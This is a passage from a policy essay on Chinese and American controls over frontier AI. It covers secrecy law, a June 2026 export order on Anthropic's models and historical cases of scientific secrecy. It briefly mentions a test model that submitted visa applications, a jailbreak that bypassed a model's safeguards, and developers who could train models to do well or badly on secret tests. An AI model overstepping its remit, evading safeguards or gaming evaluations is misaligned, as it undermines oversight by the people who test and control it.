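Chinese commentary is more open about the aim of keeping technology in China. Global Times' *China's dynamic adjustments to its tech export management* complains that American investment rules led some US funds to make their Chinese companies leave China, citing an AI video company that closed its Shenzhen entity and moved its whole team to the United States. A Hong Kong commentary, HK01's *中國禁止出口限制升級針對了誰？* (2026), describes the listed technologies as strategic assets that the state must protect and as bargaining chips against Washington. This is securitization language, but the commentary applies it to solar cells as much as to AI.

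Beijing has also used the catalogue in commercial disputes and to control commercial technology. It added algorithms in 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its US assets were sold. In July 2025 it added methods for making battery materials. The ministry's spokesperson justified the change by citing the growing use of battery technology "in sensitive fields", HK01 reported. In October 2026 the ministry used almost the same phrase about AI, biomedicine and solar power.

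A mention of defence in a ministry statement is poor evidence that an AI lab works for the military. The ministry's October statement mentioned defence uses, including unmanned equipment, in its section on solar technology, while its AI section described attacks on China's own defence systems. If such mentions showed military ties, the statement would implicate solar companies more than AI labs.

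The controls may also make it easier for the state to direct AI companies later. Officials learn from registration what each company plans to send abroad and to whom. The vague top-ten test lets them claim authority over almost any leading model. A company waiting for a licence would find it hard to refuse an unrelated request, such as switching to Huawei chips or joining a state project. Because API access is not subject to export control, companies also have a reason to keep their weights on servers in China, where the authorities can reach them.

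That argument shows that the draft would give officials leverage, but not that they want it for this purpose. They would get similar leverage from licensing battery technology. The automatic licences also weaken the argument, since an official who has to approve a release at once can't demand much in return. If officials held up a routine release until a lab changed its research plans, that would be much better evidence of direction than the licence requirement.

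### What a military or state security review would look like

Akin reports that the Equipment Development Department of the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces, joined the Commerce Ministry and customs in issuing new export controls on drones that same week in October. The military is not among the issuers of Announcement 48. The legal basis also differs, because the technology catalogue falls outside China's regime for dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Even for drones, the military's role shows that it cares who gets them but doesn't show that every manufacturer works for it.

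The public notice (2026) asked people to send comments to the Commerce Ministry's Bureau of Security and Control, which is a trade office despite its name, not a branch of state security. Although the bureau is civilian, its work includes military matters. In June it issued MOFCOM (2026), a notice that put 20 Japanese entities on an export control list for helping to strengthen Japan's military.

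A review led by the army or the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, would probably have no public comment period. The reviewers would want to examine what a lab was building and who worked on it, even if the lab had no plans to export anything. They would be unlikely to allow API access to a model they valued for secret work, because foreign users could probe what it can do. Outsiders might notice if a lab abruptly cancelled a release after officials tested the model, or withdrew foreign API access while still serving Chinese customers. Either could have another cause, such as a safety problem or a new trade dispute, but both would be more informative than a licence requirement that applies to every leading lab.

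A secret review could also accompany the public one. The July talks became known only because three people spoke to Reuters, and they may not have known about or mentioned every agency involved. The absence of military and intelligence bodies from the public record is therefore only weak evidence that they are not involved.

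## American proposals to classify frontier AI research

Only civilian bodies appear in the public record of China's AI reviews, but in the United States intelligence officials openly oversee frontier AI. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency within the Defense Department, decides which models need special attention before release, and the Director of National Intelligence chairs the White House's AI task force. Some prominent proposals go further and would make the research itself secret. But American law gives the government few ways to impose secrecy on an unwilling lab's research, and none of the steps the government has announced classifies a private lab's own research.

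### What American secrecy law can reach

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, governs most American classification. It lets designated officials classify information if the government owns or controls it, or if someone produced it for the government. The officials must also be able to describe how its disclosure would damage national security. Under the order, they cannot classify a training method that a lab invents with its own money. If the Defense Department pays the same lab to adapt a model for tracking submarines, officials can classify the results.

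The order defines control as the authority of the agency that originated the information. Lending the NSA a model for a month of testing therefore doesn't seem to bring the model under the order, although the NSA can classify its own findings about the model.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 reaches further. It classes information about the design of nuclear weapons and the production of their fuel as Restricted Data, which is secret from its creation, whoever produces it. The law doesn't cover AI training methods, but it could cover a model's output if a user gets the model to work out a bomb design. AI labs therefore have a reason to deal with nuclear secrets even if they do no weapons work. Anthropic, for example, has worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American warheads, to test whether its models reveal dangerous nuclear information.

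The best-known court test of Restricted Data is *United States v. Progressive* (1979). The government asked a federal judge to stop *The Progressive*, a political magazine, from printing an article about how the hydrogen bomb works. Howard Morland had pieced the article together from unclassified sources and interviews. The judge issued a preliminary injunction, but the government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper had printed similar information. No higher court decided whether the First Amendment allows the government to keep a private citizen's own ideas secret.

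A similar law for AI would face the same question. Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that using classification to stop researchers from publishing would be a "classic prior restraint", a ban on speech before it happens. Courts presume such bans unconstitutional unless the government shows a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. Even the hydrogen bomb case, about as strong an example as a government could find, ended inconclusively. A paper on cheaper training would be much harder to suppress, because it does harm only if someone later uses it to build a dangerous model.

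Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects algorithms but not model weights. They draw on a 1990s case about Daniel Bernstein, who needed an arms-export licence to publish his encryption program, Snuffle. A district court agreed with him that software can be speech. They read the appeals court's decision as excluding object code, the version of a program that a machine runs and people don't normally read. The case set no binding precedent, but if other courts follow that reasoning, the government could more easily stop a lab from releasing a model than from explaining how it built one.

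The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 already lets the patent office order an applicant to keep an invention secret when a defence agency asks, even if the inventor used no public money. About 6,000 of these orders were in force in the early 2020s. An AI lab can avoid them by not applying for a patent, and labs often prefer to keep their training methods as trade secrets anyway.

Export rules are harder to avoid. They treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, called a "deemed export". The Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement on one company by confidential letter, without consulting anyone. Such a letter is the fastest way to restrict access to a private lab's unpublished research, but it applies only to foreign recipients.

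Classification at a frontier lab would probably start with a contract, because the government's safest legal route is to get the lab's consent. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court upheld an agreement that required a former CIA officer to submit his writings for review before publication. Lab employees who accepted security clearances in return for government data or contracts would sign similar agreements, which would remove most of the First Amendment problem. If a lab refused, Mark and Scher think the government would need a new law, because courts expect Congress to authorise decisions of this importance.

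### The proposals and their reasons

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, the best-known argument for much tighter security at the labs. He thought AI could plausibly do the work of AI researchers by 2027, and that the labs' security was so weak that they were in effect giving their discoveries to China. He worried about the security of both model weights and what he called algorithmic secrets, the ideas behind better training. His proposals included intensive vetting, work in secure rooms designed for handling intelligence, strict separation of projects and less freedom for staff to leave. He didn't think private companies could do this alone, and expected the government to take charge of a national project by 2027 or 2028.

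That project would also give the United States a military advantage, so the proposal would both protect the labs and absorb them into the military. A government can adopt the vetting and secure rooms without the rest of the proposal, although a reader who takes it as a forecast will naturally see each new security measure at a lab as a step towards military work.

The RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) treats protection separately. At its highest security level, a lab should be able to withstand a top-priority operation by the most capable states. RAND suggests isolated networks and physical limits on how fast data can leave them. At one byte per parameter, a model the size of DeepSeek's V4-Pro takes up 1.6 terabytes. If the only connection carries 100 kilobytes a second, copying the model takes

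$$\frac{1.6\times10^{12}}{10^{5}} = 1.6\times10^{7}\ \text{seconds} \approx 185\ \text{days}.$$

A slow network connection can protect model weights because the files are large, but a one-page description of a training technique would pass through it in a fraction of a second, and an engineer could memorize the description. A state that wants to protect ideas therefore has to control people, which is why research secrecy tends to bring travel limits.

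RAND also considers attacks through staff, such as bribing or extorting employees and planting agents as job applicants. It recommends that labs give fewer people access to the weights and set up programmes to detect insider threats. A private company could do all this for commercial reasons, without classifying anything.

Other proposals would pool frontier work in one secure project run by several countries. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed, mainly for safety, a Multinational AGI Consortium with the exclusive right to develop the most advanced AI, while its members banned such work elsewhere. But if such a project employed people with American clearances, the travel rules for clearance holders would apply to them, and from outside the project would look much like a weapons laboratory even if it wasn't building weapons.

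Mark and Scher examine a scheme modelled on the Atomic Energy Act, though they do not say it should be a priority. The scheme would let agencies classify certain kinds of AI research, including work done outside government, and researchers could release their findings once the government had declassified them. In practice, the government would review research before publication. They argue this could keep dangerous methods from rogue actors and help the United States stay ahead of rivals. Even a classification law could therefore be a safety measure, with no military project behind it.

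Official proposals have been milder. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for helping developers guard against spies and insiders, and for secure data centres for military and intelligence use. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require developers to take part in an Energy Department evaluation programme that would include classified testing. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the act would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology over the internet. None of these measures would make a lab's research secret.

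### The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The two share an underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards and was open to the public. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known American use of export controls on a specific frontier model. Anthropic could not reliably sort its customers by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours.

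Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explicitly includes "foreign national Anthropic employees", inside or outside the country, among those the order covered. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, which analyses the letter that Bloomberg later published, adds that the definition of a foreign national left out lawful permanent residents, so a French engineer with a green card could keep using the models, while one on a temporary work visa could not.

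The exclusion was short. On 26 June the Commerce Department let selected organisations (about 100, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*, 2026) use Mythos 5 again. The department's letter, quoted in Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026), also exempted Anthropic's foreign employees. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Since the quoted exemption covers only Mythos, the foreign staff seem to have regained access to the version with fewer safeguards four days before the public one. That order would be strange if officials had mainly feared what those employees might learn.

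The dispute was about misuse, and neither side claimed that an employee had leaked research. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, reports that Amazon had told the government about a jailbreak that bypassed Fable's safeguards and was said to give users Mythos-level abilities. Anthropic replied that the technique had revealed only a few minor, known software flaws that other public models could also find. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, gave a more alarming account, saying that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

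As the Harvard Law Review essay explains, the letter cited a rule on "military-intelligence end uses", which is meant to stop military-intelligence users from countries such as China and Russia from obtaining American technology. An analyst could easily mistake this citation for evidence that American intelligence wanted the models. The department didn't explain how it justified a ban on everyone from Canadians to Japanese, or which military uses it had in mind. It also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, which is much better evidence of securitization.

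The order's legal basis was weakest where it applied to customers. The Harvard Law Review essay questions whether Anthropic releases technology to a customer who never sees the weights, and China's Commerce Ministry takes the same view of API access. Legion LegalTech, a company that used Anthropic's models, sued over the order on 23 June. The basis was stronger for employees who work directly with the weights, which both the essay and Rozenshtein consider a much better fit for the rules.

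A future order could therefore cover only the weights, which would give it a stronger legal basis. It would affect foreign staff without interrupting service to customers, so outsiders might never hear of it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the government doesn't publish these letters, although it has sent them fairly regularly to companies that sell chip technology to China. The June order became public the same evening because Anthropic had to explain why its products were suddenly unavailable. The lack of other known orders is therefore weak evidence that none exist.

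A little evidence suggests that officials had considered restricting staff as an aim in itself. *Anthropic suspends all access to Mythos model* (Gold, 2026) cites a source who said that early discussions of an executive order on AI had included a ban on foreign nationals working on such models, but the idea never reached a draft.

### A secret test and an unpublished framework

President Trump issued that executive order, number 14409, on 2 June, ten days before the letter to Anthropic. The text in the Federal Register (2026) requires a classified process to measure AI models' cyber capabilities and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes the decision. The government then asks participating developers for up to 30 days' access to the model before the first outside partners receive it.

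Developers can choose whether to hand over a model early. However, Breaking Defense (2026) points out that they cannot opt out of having the NSA assess it, and that they may not learn the result because the order requires the government to share assessments only "as appropriate".

The framework for early access met its 1 August deadline. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. As Constantin reported, the framework is unpublished but not classified, while the benchmarks and thresholds are classified. Outsiders can often obtain an unclassified document later, through a leak, a lawsuit or a change of policy, without anyone committing the crime of disclosing state secrets. Analysts should therefore not describe the whole framework as classified.

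The benchmarks are nevertheless an actual case of classification in frontier AI. The government can classify them because they are its own work. It also has a good defensive reason to do so, since developers who knew the questions could train their models to do well or badly on them. But the NSA also breaks into foreign computer systems, so it might want to know which models could help with that. The order doesn't show which motive matters more.

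A lab that discusses secret test results with the NSA will need some employees with clearances and a secure place to meet. We should therefore expect the testing scheme to lead to both at several leading labs, even if none of them does intelligence work.

### The Super Intelligence Force

The White House's Super Intelligence Force brings the labs into contact with intelligence and defence officials. President Trump announced it in early October 2026, and Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. Emil Michael, an undersecretary of defence and one of its vice chairs, is to build a system for labs to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

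The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, which started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle the technology. The members agreed to commission the President's science advisers to write a report on AI risks, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. According to the White House, they did not discuss any new laws or rules. The task force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

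It seems to have published no findings by early December. The Justice Department has set up its own task force to coordinate investigations and serve as the main contact for Clayton's group. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) lists the aims of the department's task force as coordinating enforcement, protecting American AI from misuse and supporting innovation.

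Clayton's role shows that the White House regards frontier AI as a matter of national security, but it is poor evidence that the military is absorbing the labs, because the task force's known work concerns accidents and misuse. Once Michael's reporting system exists, a lab might contact the Pentagon regularly just because its models keep misbehaving.

### Objections to secrecy, and the replies

The most immediate objection to secrecy is that outsiders can no longer catch mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises Executive Order 14409 for letting the NSA's director both set the standard and decide which models meet it. It recommends bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and do not depend on money from AI developers. Their specialists could check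 the tests without publishing them.

This is a good answer to technical mistakes, but the public still couldn't judge whether officials had used the tests fairly. After the June order, for example, some observers suspected that officials had singled out Anthropic because the company was already fighting the administration in court over its designation as a supply chain risk. Anthropic could at least describe the jailbreak and compare it with what other models could do. If the evidence had been classified, its executives might have risked prosecution by making the same argument.

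Secrecy could also slow safety research. Rozenshtein warns that controls on foreign staff might exclude researchers who could fix the problems that worry the government. Supporters can reply that exemptions solve this, and the Commerce Department did exempt Anthropic's employees after two weeks, but that is a long delay if a dangerous flaw needs fixing. Supporters could also propose classifying research that makes models more capable and leaving safety work open, but much research does both. For instance, an explanation of how a jailbreak works helps both engineers trying to block it and hackers trying to use it.

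The loss of foreign employees might do more lasting damage. Rozenshtein thinks a permanent control on weights would make it very difficult for American labs to recruit abroad, and so threaten the American lead that the control was meant to protect. The government could instead vet foreigners individually, as the Manhattan Project did with refugee physicists, but that takes time, and an engineer who can start at a London lab next month may not wait for an American background check.

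The arms race objection is that if an American lab went silent, Chinese officials might assume it was building a weapon and speed up their own programme. Reuters' sources said Chinese officials were already worried that Washington might use Mythos, a model Anthropic had announced publicly, against Chinese software. They would know even less about an unannounced model.

Aschenbrenner answers that the race has already begun and that a comfortable lead would let the United States slow down when safety required it. This depends on secrecy preserving a lead. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading. If DeepSeek was right that V4 trailed the best American models by three to six months, there may be little lead to protect, although Aschenbrenner could say that the gap is small because the labs failed to keep their secrets.

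### How much each step counts as evidence

An essay, a bill and a binding order can all call for the same restriction, but they say very different things about the state.

| Step | American example | Whom it binds | What it is good evidence of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essay | *Situational Awareness* (2024) | Nobody | The author's views |
| Bill | Remote Access Security Act, after the House vote | Nobody until it becomes law | What one chamber will support |
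| Government review | Executive Order 14409 | Agencies, and labs that agree to early access | Officials' view of frontier models as a security matter |
| Order to a lab | The June 2026 letter | Anthropic, including its foreign staff | Securitization of particular models |
| Classification of a lab's research | None publicly known | Everyone with access | Secret work for the government, or a new secrecy law |

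An essay takes little effort to write and can become famous without any official agreeing with it. It is stronger evidence of securitization when officials adopt the measures it proposes, though they may have thought of them independently. Members of Congress introduce well over 10,000 bills in each two-year session, and only a few per cent become law. A bill that has passed the House is stronger evidence than one that a single senator has introduced, but it still doesn't show what the executive is doing.

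The June letter is much stronger evidence because the government was willing to disrupt a product that, according to Anthropic, hundreds of millions of people could use. But officials withdrew the order after 18 days, which suggests they wanted to fix a particular problem and had no settled plan to keep foreigners away from frontier models. An order that covered several labs and stayed in force for a year would be better evidence of such a plan.

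The significance of a classification decision depends on what is classified and under what authority. The NSA has classified its AI benchmarks, but we can infer almost nothing from that about any lab's research. If officials classified a lab's training methods under a defence contract, that would suggest military absorption, whereas a general law like the one Mark and Scher discuss would cover even labs with no military customers.

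### Traces that real classification would leave

Classified research requires people with security clearances and approved facilities. American companies have trouble hiding all of this, so an analyst could look for signs of such research in several places.

- Job advertisements. American employers usually state when a post requires a clearance. A lab that sells software to the government will advertise such posts in its public-sector team, so these count for little. The same requirement in advertisements for people who train its main models would be a much better sign.
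- Secure facilities. A company can't simply apply for permission to hold classified material. A government agency or a contractor that already has permission must sponsor it, which normally means that there is classified work to do. Building plans, leases and advertisements for security officers may reveal the site.
- Ownership. The government examines foreign influence over companies that hold secrets. A lab with large foreign investors might have to change its board or give control of the secret work to a separate American subsidiary.
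- Foreign staff. Only American citizens can normally get a clearance. If a lab classified its core research, many non-citizens would have to change projects or leave at about the same time. The Labor Department publishes employers' applications for skilled foreign workers, so an analyst could check whether a lab had stopped seeking visas for researchers while it continued to hire Americans.
- Publications. A new notice that a government office has cleared a paper for release would be more direct evidence than names missing from the author lists.

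Each of these has innocent explanations. The NSA's testing alone could account for a few cleared employees and a secure room. A lab might stop applying for visas because of new fees or a hiring freeze, and researchers often leave for competitors. Several changes in the same research team within a few months would be much harder to explain this way, especially if its foreign members moved to other projects while their American colleagues stopped publishing.

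A small secret project could easily leave none of these traces, just as it could go unnoticed in a count of publications. A lab could send 20 American citizens to work in an existing government building without needing a new facility or moving its foreign employees.

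## Earlier cases in which scientific silence was read as a sign

In April 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist serving as an air force lieutenant, wrote to Stalin that the country urgently needed a nuclear research programme. He had noticed that American journals no longer printed papers on nuclear physics, and correctly concluded that the United States was running a secret project. But the American silence had begun before there was much of a project to hide, and people who read later silences the same way were often wrong.

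### Fission papers, 1939–42

Mark and Scher quote Enrico Fermi's remark that physicists, not generals or security officers, began the secrecy. Fermi gave most of the credit to Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee. Spencer Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976) reconstructs the story from private papers and interviews.

In the mid-1930s Szilard patented the idea of a nuclear chain reaction and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret, although the mechanisms he was considering could not have worked. When news of uranium fission reached him in New York in January 1939, he proposed that laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark withhold their results. Scientists would still send papers to journals to establish who had been first, but the editors would delay printing and the laboratories would exchange manuscripts. Fermi's first response was "Nuts!", though he later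 agreed to go along if the majority wanted it.

The plan failed in Paris. Frédéric Joliot's group doubted that everyone would keep to such a pact, and worried about losing credit and funding. An American press release also misled them into thinking the main result was already out. On 22 April 1939 *Nature* published their estimate that each fission released three to four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5), enough to make a chain reaction look possible. By the end of the month, according to Literary Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb*, the *New York Times* had run a headline warning that a bit of uranium could wreck New York.

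The first official programmes started because the French paper's publication prompted scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments. Open papers could alarm Soviet scientists too. In February 1941 V. A. Maslov (1941) relied on recent research, most of it published abroad, when he asked the defence commissar to organise work on military uses of atomic energy.

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission. American physicists followed in 1940. Szilard withheld a paper on reactor design, and an administrator at Columbia University asked Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which meant a reactor could use graphite. German scientists later got this measurement wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. In June 1940 Gregory Breit of the University of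 Wisconsin set up a committee that read fission papers for the journals and held back the sensitive ones. Weart stresses that the government took no part. When Szilard asked the government's uranium committee for help in April, an admiral suggested that the physicists censor themselves.

By the summer of 1940, American physicists had almost completely stopped publishing fission research, while the government's uranium committee did very little. A Soviet reader who concluded then, as Flyorov later did, that the Americans were building a bomb would have been more than a year early, because President Roosevelt did not back a full-scale effort until the autumn of 1941. The physicists had stopped publishing because they feared someone might build a bomb, so their silence was good evidence of that fear but much weaker evidence that anyone had started.

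Flyorov's evidence was nevertheless unusually strong. In January 1940, a review by Louis Turner of Princeton covered nearly a hundred papers on fission, all published within about a year of its discovery. Two years later, every American laboratory had stopped publishing on the subject at once, and the best-known authors' names had disappeared from the journals. Few things would make a whole field stop publishing, though a single lab may do so for private reasons. Flyorov also knew that there was more to discover, because he and a colleague had found in 1940 that uranium sometimes splits without being hit by a neutron.

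In another version of the story, repeated on the bookseller's blog JF Ptak Science Books, his clue was that no American responded to this discovery. That would have been a much weaker clue because, as the blog points out, the Soviet Union then had a pact with Nazi Germany, which was reason enough for Americans not to reply.

The letter's influence is doubtful. In a 1995 review of David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* for The New York Review of Books, the physicist Rudolf Peierls wrote that it was not clear whether the letter alone would have made a difference. Stalin may never have seen it, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*. Soviet spies had also already reported on Britain's plans. One of them confirmed from London in September 1941 that Britain had decided to build a bomb, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995). By October, Soviet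 intelligence had one of the two reports in which a British committee examined the military use of atomic energy, according to Boris Dyakov's history for the Ioffe Institute (2013).

On 28 September 1942, Stalin ordered uranium work to resume. Historians disagree somewhat about how much credit to give spies and how much to give Soviet scientists. Högselius and Klüppelberg's *Bomb Geographies* attributes the Kremlin's growing interest to the spies' reports, and Chernyshev (2025), who works at Russia's main nuclear weapons centre, calls intelligence "paramount" for the years up to 1945. The Wilson Center also credits pressure from Stalin's own scientists.

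Flyorov's inference was about the United States, where Soviet spies were less far ahead of him. Merkulov (1944), the commissar for state security, wrote that important data on the start of American work had arrived in 1942 and 1943. Flyorov may therefore have deduced that the American project existed about as early as the intelligence service had solid information on it. But he could deduce only its existence, whereas Soviet scientists learned how the plutonium bomb worked from Klaus Fuchs, a spy inside the project.

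An American who applied Flyorov's reasoning to Soviet physics in early 1942 would have mistaken the gap in the literature, the vanished names and an unpublished result for signs of a bomb project. The Soviet Union did not yet have one, and its nuclear research had practically stopped after the German invasion of June 1941. Dyakov mentions that Igor Kurchatov, who later led the Soviet bomb project, was demagnetising warships to protect them from mines. Two other physicists, Yakov Zeldovich and Yuli Khariton, had sent a journal the second half of a review containing a correct estimate of the critical mass, the amount of material needed to sustain a chain reaction. That half was not published until 1983.

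In June 1943, three years after physicists began censoring themselves, the US Office of Censorship asked some 13,000 newspapers and all radio stations to avoid mentioning atomic energy, cyclotrons and nine listed elements, including uranium. New York Review of Science Fiction (2017) reproduces the request. It was confidential, but it gave thousands of editors a list of the subjects the government wanted to keep out of public attention.

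### German lecture lists

Peierls had a personal interest in the question he discussed in that review. In 1940 he and Otto Frisch, both refugees working in Birmingham, had calculated that a bomb would need only a small amount of the rare isotope uranium-235, and they feared that German physicists had made the same calculation. Peierls later recalled looking for signs of a German project in the lists of university lecture courses that a German physics journal printed each term. He found that most physicists were at their usual universities, teaching their usual subjects, and concluded that Germany had no crash programme. British intelligence meanwhile tried to follow the few people a bomb project could hardly do without, above all Werner Heisenberg.

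The conclusion was correct. Flyorov joined a Soviet mission to Germany in 1945 that found the German project had not advanced very far, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History.

Peierls's check of lecture lists was in one respect better than Flyorov's check for missing publications. Physicists can stop publishing without starting a project, as they did in America in 1940, but a crash programme has to take many physicists away from their other work. Full lecture lists were therefore strong evidence against a large project but weak evidence against a small one, because a professor can teach and do secret research in the same week. Heisenberg kept his chair in Leipzig during the first years of the war while he advised on reactor experiments in Berlin. Checking an AI lab's author lists could miss a small secret project for the same reason.

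Vacant academic posts are harder to interpret than filled ones. From late 1940, hundreds of American physicists left their universities for a new laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where they developed radar. A German reading American lecture lists would have seen that the physicists had gone and could easily have guessed that they were building a bomb.

After the war, American and British intelligence tried to follow the Soviet atomic programme by finding out which German scientists it had recruited. This was difficult because, as the CIA's *On Soviet Nuclear Scent* explains, the Soviets were hiring many hundreds of Germans and Austrians for programmes of all sorts. By the end of the year the analysts had nevertheless worked out that well over a hundred technicians were involved in atomic work. Their early results encouraged the US Air Force to start watching for a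 Soviet test two years before anyone expected one. The analysts succeeded by finding out who was hiring each group, since they would have learned little about the bomb from the number of departures alone.

### Cryptography in the 1970s and 1980s

Until the mid-1970s, the NSA did almost all the serious cryptography in the United States. Then academics began to publish on the subject. In November 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman described public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate securely without first agreeing on a secret key. Each person publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, and keeps a second key private to decrypt it. A year later, Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman had a practical version, known as RSA.

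In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, wrote to the engineering society that published much of the research on cryptography and warned that its authors might be breaking arms-export rules. The agency said he had acted on his own, and a Senate committee later accepted this. In 1978 the patent office imposed secrecy orders on two inventions, a cipher device by George Davida of the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee and a cheap voice scrambler from a group in Seattle. It withdrew both orders within months, after protests.

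Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, then sought a compromise. In 1981 a study group under the American Council on Education recommended that authors voluntarily send their papers to the agency before publication and remain free to ignore its advice. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. The agency seems to have asked for few changes, and the open literature kept growing.

The episode was a clear case of attempted securitization, but the NSA had to argue with these researchers because they did not work for it, which is evidence that the state had not absorbed them.

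The most important secret work in cryptography produced no visible silence. At GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, James Ellis had worked out the principle of public-key encryption by 1970. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a young mathematician who had joined the agency only weeks earlier, found a method essentially the same as RSA. Malcolm Williamson soon afterwards found an equivalent of Diffie and Hellman's key exchange. GCHQ revealed this work only in December 1997. Outsiders could not have noticed a gap, because the three men had not published on cryptography before.

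For the same reason, counting an AI lab's publications would not reveal graduates whom it had hired straight into a closed team.

IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard with advice from the NSA, and the US government adopted it in 1977. IBM did not explain how it had chosen the tables that scramble the data. This silence led the cryptographers Diffie and Hellman, along with other critics, to suspect wrongly that the tables might contain a hidden weakness that would let the NSA read messages.

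In 1990 Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published a new way of attacking ciphers and found that the Data Encryption Standard resisted it surprisingly well. Don Coppersmith, one of the standard's designers at IBM, explained why in 1994. His team had already known about the attack in 1974 and had chosen the cipher's tables to withstand it. After discussions with the NSA, IBM kept its reasons secret to avoid revealing the attack. Critics were right that the standard's 56-bit keys were too short, but the unexplained tables had protected users against this attack.

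### Laser enrichment and chipmaking machines

In the 1990s the Australian company Silex Systems developed a way of enriching uranium with lasers, which act selectively on molecules that contain uranium-235. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent of this isotope. Most power reactors need 3 to 5 per cent, and bombs usually around 90 per cent, so the same process could in principle produce material for either. In 2001 the US Energy Department classified parts of the technology as Restricted Data, a category of nuclear secrets that can include private work. This seems to be the only known case in which the department has applied that category to technology a private company developed with its own money.

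The work had a commercial purpose, but someone who saw only the classification, and perhaps a few advertisements for staff with security clearances, might well have suspected a weapons project. General Electric took a licence in 2006 to develop the process, and in 2012 American regulators approved a plant in North Carolina to make reactor fuel. The companies never built it and later planned one in Kentucky instead.

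The government kept the laser enrichment process secret because other countries might copy it. Critics of the technology feared that a laser plant could be small enough to hide. The American military did not need the process itself, because it already had enough enriched uranium for its warheads.

The secrecy around China's attempt to build its own advanced chipmaking machines is far stricter. These machines use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest patterns on chips. Only the Dutch company ASML sells them, and export controls keep them out of China. In December 2025 Reuters reported, citing people with knowledge of the project, that a Shenzhen team including former ASML engineers had completed a prototype earlier that year. It generated the light but had not yet made a working chip. Officials were aiming for working chips in 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was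 more realistic.

According to Reuters, one recruit received an identity card in a false name and then recognised former colleagues who were also using aliases. Nobody outside the compound was supposed to know what the staff were building, or even that they were there. Huawei, which coordinates the wider effort, had some chip staff sleep on site during the working week, and teams with sensitive tasks had limited use of their phones.

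The reported aim of the Shenzhen project was to free Chinese chipmaking from foreign suppliers, although many readers would assume that DeepSeek was building weapons if reporters discovered rules like these there. The army would benefit, since advanced chips go into weapons as well as phones, but the secrecy does not show that the army runs the project or will be its main customer. The account describes securitization together with state direction of industry. It rests on unnamed sources, and nobody seems to have deduced the project beforehand from missing papers or engineers.

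### China's missing supercomputers

The Top500 list ranks the world's fastest supercomputers twice a year, using standard test results that owners submit voluntarily. Chinese machines held first place from 2013 to 2017. In November 2019 China had 228 systems on the list, more than any other country. Five years later it had 63. Since about 2021, specialists have believed that China operates at least two machines capable of $10^{18}$ operations a second. These would have ranked at or near the top, but their owners did not submit results.

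One explanation is that the owners wanted to avoid American sanctions. In 2015 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to several Chinese supercomputing centres that it linked to nuclear weapons research. In April 2021 it added seven more supercomputing organisations, citing military modernisation and weapons of mass destruction. An owner who depended on American components would have had good reason not to advertise a new machine. The other explanation is that some machines do defence work that China wants to hide.

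These explanations are hard to separate because Washington imposes the sanctions on the grounds that the machines do defence work. A centre that fears being accused of such work will stay off the list whether it is a civilian or a weapons centre.

Many of the 228 systems belonged to internet and telecommunications companies, so a wish to hide weapons research cannot explain most of the fall. Chinese scientists have also published work done on one of the unlisted machines, the new Sunway system, including a simulation of a quantum computer that won the Gordon Bell Prize, a leading supercomputing award, in 2021. A government that wanted to keep the machine itself secret would hardly have allowed that. What else the machine does remains an open question.

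### The bomber gap and the missile gap

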